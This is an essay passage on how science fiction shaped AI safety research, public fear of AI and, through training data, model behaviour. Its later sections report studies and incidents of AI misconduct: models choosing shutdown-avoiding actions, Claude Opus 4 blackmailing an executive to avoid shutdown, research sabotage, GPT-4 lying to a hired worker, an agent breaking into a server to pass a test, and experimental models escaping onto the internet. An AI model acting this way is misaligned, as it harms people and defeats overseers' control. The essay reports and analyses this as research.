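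The table covers only influences that somebody wrote down, so it omits a researcher who saw *The Terminator* at 15 and never mentioned it. But a citation can make a story seem more influential than it was, because a famous robot is an easy way to open a paper about something else.

### What would be missing without the stories

The evidence for fiction's influence is strongest where one person worked in both fields. Vinge arrived at the idea of the singularity partly through a story he could not write, and Minsky used machines from the work of four novelists to explain how a small design mistake could become dangerous. Weld and Etzioni wrote no fiction, but they took from Asimov the principle that avoiding harm comes before obedience, and they acknowledged the debt in their paper's title.

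Without the stories, somebody would still have had to restrain the softbots, and researchers could have found much of Vinge's argument in Good's 1965 paper. In both cases, fiction affected how researchers framed the problem more than whether the problem existed.

Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who took up this work because of a book of fiction, though it was Vinge's note on the singularity, not the stories printed with it, that persuaded him.

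Much of the other work would have gone ahead without these films and novels. CPSR was responding to a military programme and cited real false alarms. Leveson studied a radiation machine that had killed patients. Omohundro started from a theorem about consistent preferences. Even NSDD-145 dealt with weaknesses that the NSA had known about long before *WarGames*.

Fiction and research may also have had a common cause. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies a theory from cultural studies in which monsters embody fears that a society already has. On that view, fear of real missiles led to both films and research papers about computers that control them. Tlili's essay is an interpretation without measurements, so it cannot show that this happened. But a common cause fits the Cold War cases better than the idea that novelists alerted the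 scientists, since both groups could read about the weapons in a newspaper.

### Why a film in the same year proves little

Stories about dangerous machines are so common that almost any document will appear soon after one, so timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Suppose that such films open at random times, on average once a year. Even if films have no influence, the chance that at least one opened in the twelve months before a given document is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. If a recent film caused the document, the chance is 100 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking influence and coincidence equally likely, and then learns that there was such a film, should raise the probability of influence from 50 per cent to only 1 / (1 + 0.63), or about 61 per cent. With two films a year, the figure falls to 54 per cent, and counting novels and television brings it even closer to 50.

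Dates are more useful for ruling out a story's influence than for proving it. *The Terminator* opened after Reagan had signed NSDD-145, and the discussions that led to CPSR began about two years before *WarGames*.

A statement from the time that gives the story as a reason for acting is much better evidence than timing alone. The Singularity Institute's announcement of "3 Laws Unsafe" is one example. Accounts from decades later are weaker, because people remember a good anecdote more easily than a committee meeting. Drafts from before and after a film's release would also help, if the later ones took up something specific to its plot. For NSDD-145, a June 1983 memo that passed on Reagan's question and asked for a new policy would strengthen the case that the film led to the directive, while a draft from that May would weaken it.

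A comparison of two similar agencies facing the same threat would be even better evidence. If only the one whose head had seen the film acted, the film would be a likely cause. Such pairs are rare. The closest comparison here is with Congress's auditors, who also wanted a comprehensive policy in 1983.

### Measurements of public fear

Fiction could also have prompted this work indirectly, by frightening the public until researchers felt they had to respond. Horvitz gave public anxiety as one reason for the AAAI panel, and he later helped measure it. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. From these they took about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each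 paragraph's optimism about AI and marked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

The share of articles about AI that expressed this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. The number of articles about AI also rose steeply from late 2009. But over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

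The trend rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year. Because mentions were scarce, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three workers had marked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to agree removed those errors but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. They also trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar trend. The posts do not go back far enough to confirm the comparison with the 1980s.

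The study provides less evidence about what caused the fear. Fast and Horvitz used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples when they defined loss of control, so an article about a film could count as an expression of fear. Their two measures of fiction also show different trends. The newspaper's own subject label "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, long before the fear increased, but the workers' labels show that AI in fiction became a more common topic over time. One of the articles they quote as an example of the fear is the 2009 report on Horvitz's own panel, so in that case researchers' worries had produced the newspaper coverage.

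Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel for *Scary Robots* and weighted the answers to represent the population of the United Kingdom. They described four hopes and four fears about AI and asked which ones people had come across in the media or in conversation. People then rated each one from 1 to 10 on two scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as likely.

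| Narrative | Recognised it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI strengthens the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Medicine lets people live for ever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
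| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues called the third narrative "Uprising", but respondents saw only a statement that AI might let computers become more powerful than people. Someone who had never seen a film about robots could have recognised this from an interview with Stephen Hawking. Before seeing the list of narratives, 622 respondents explained in their own words what AI is. A quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, most often Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody had asked where their ideas came from, so more than 14 may have drawn on fiction. Cave and colleagues thought 14 was too few to support a conclusion.

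Recognising a danger also doesn't mean acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In a more recent survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, the British public also worried about jobs, and two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. If public pressure now drives regulation, much of that pressure probably comes from fears that have little to do with machines taking control.

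### Did fiction make the subject look unserious?

Some researchers think that fiction delayed the work. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested four reasons why so little technical writing addressed the risk of human extinction from AI. One was that the idea had first become popular as a science fiction trope. They added that recent media reports relied heavily on such stories, and called this "a deterrent for some academics".

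These two people knew the field, but they did not count how many academics had stayed away or ask them why. Academics had enough reasons to avoid the subject even without embarrassment about robots. The two gave three other reasons that have nothing to do with fiction: the problem involves too many people for one researcher to solve, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do, and researchers tend to explain useful work through smaller, more concrete problems. As far as the records show, fiction also had nothing to do with McCarthy's remark in 1972 that it was "too early to speculate."

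Fiction did embarrass researchers, though. Joy complained that people dismissed the dangers as science fiction, and Hawking and his co-authors warned readers against doing the same. Researchers who wanted to be taken seriously spent some effort explaining what they did not mean, as Bostrom did when he warned about good-story bias.

A second complaint is that films make people think of the wrong kind of machine. Cave and colleagues feared that picturing AI as a robot would draw attention to armed killers and away from biased algorithms. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* discusses the limits of the usual stories and suggests how journalists, officials and researchers could move beyond them. Picturing a rebellious humanoid does little to help people understand a program that ranks job applicants, and not much more to help them understand an agent that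 breaks into a server to pass a test.

Some of the stories people now tell about real AI systems are embellished. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had hired a person online to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about being a robot. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), points to the transcripts of the experiment and calls his version "wildly misleading". She objects more generally to stories in which AI develops a will to survive, because she thinks they reveal more about people than about language models. Her criticism applies well to Harari's story, but it does not rebut the argument that a machine could avoid a shutdown merely to finish its task.

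Events have also made the comparison with fiction harder to dismiss. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (August 2026) appeared after both companies had admitted that experimental models had got onto the wider internet. The headline uses the language of films, but the summary beneath it blames designers for failing to account for what their systems could do, a concern CPSR would have recognised.

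Among experts, at least, the debate about AI risk seems to involve more than fiction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would require software that never contains a single bug. Evidence can bear on both claims, even if fiction influenced the men who made them. But the study covered only what people said, so it could not show whether a story had first made one of the forecasts seem plausible.

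In fiction's defence, there were long periods when few others took up the subject. Good and LaChat both remarked on this, two decades apart, and Michie never managed to hold a second meeting like the one at Villa Serbelloni. During those years, novels and films kept the question in front of people who might one day work on it. Several of them, including Clarke, Weld, Etzioni and Yudkowsky, later named the stories they had used.

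The evidence that fiction drew people into the field is better than the evidence that it put researchers off, because it consists of particular people and papers. This comparison is somewhat unfair to those who think fiction did harm, since a researcher put off by *The Terminator* would have left nothing to cite. Both effects could have occurred at once, with the same films attracting a few outsiders and making established academics keep their distance. The benefit probably shrank after 2000, once the subject had its own organisations, while the embarrassment fiction caused continued for at least another decade.

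### Stories as training data

Fiction could now influence how AI behaves through the text used to train large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes novels, film plots and essays about rogue AI. They then train them further to behave as helpful assistants. A model that learns from this writing how an AI usually behaves might then behave that way itself. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means pursuing something other than what a system's designers or users want. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical".

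Researchers can't test how history would have gone without *WarGames* (1983), but they can train the same model on different texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL, replacing about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, in which AIs facing a high-stakes choice behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

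Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always tempting, for instance because it let the AI avoid being shut down. They had written matching documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and none for the other 1,503, which tested whether the effect would spread to new situations. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

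| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The frightening documents had little effect. They raised the rate of misbehaviour from 45 to 51 per cent on the scenarios they matched and did not raise it on new ones. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent, so neither rate suggests a settled preference for misbehaviour. Filtering had a larger effect, and adding good examples had by far the largest.

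After further training, however, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already seen. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

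These are small models by current standards, and cost kept Tice and colleagues from repeating each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over hours with real tools. The main limit for the question about fiction is that the experiment tests the effect of writing about AI in general. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots, and the filter removed serious discussion of AI along with fiction about machines like HAL. If writing about AI does make models behave worse, the safety researchers' own warnings may be part of the cause.

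Anthropic blamed fiction more directly. In tests it described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 ran an invented company's email system and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In up to 96 per cent of trials, it threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the model had treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act, "most likely" from science fiction.

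Their evidence is suggestive. In a related test about sabotaging research, a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character. Training on 14 million tokens, or word fragments, of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not involve blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, reports that a larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Claude should follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

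But a successful remedy does not show what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues got at least as good a result without any stories, by training a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent on three tests, including one involving blackmail. Good examples may help regardless of why the model misbehaved. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the original safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice at using tools such as email. Anthropic was responsible for that gap, which would have mattered even if the model had picked up its bad habits somewhere else.

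The company's public statement was less careful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes a post in which Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". That phrase covers far more than science fiction and could include forum posts by people worried about AI. Anthropic also has an interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on other people's writing.

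The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a scenario in which AI systems deceive their makers, and critics told it to stop giving models ideas. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that it was not too concerned. Tice and colleagues later based some of their test questions on the scenario.

Ed Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, thinks people have given models thousands of frightening tales about AI, and he would rather give them better ones. The experiments partly support him, since adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. To learn how much harm the frightening stories do by themselves, researchers would have to remove only the fiction and keep the news reports and safety papers.
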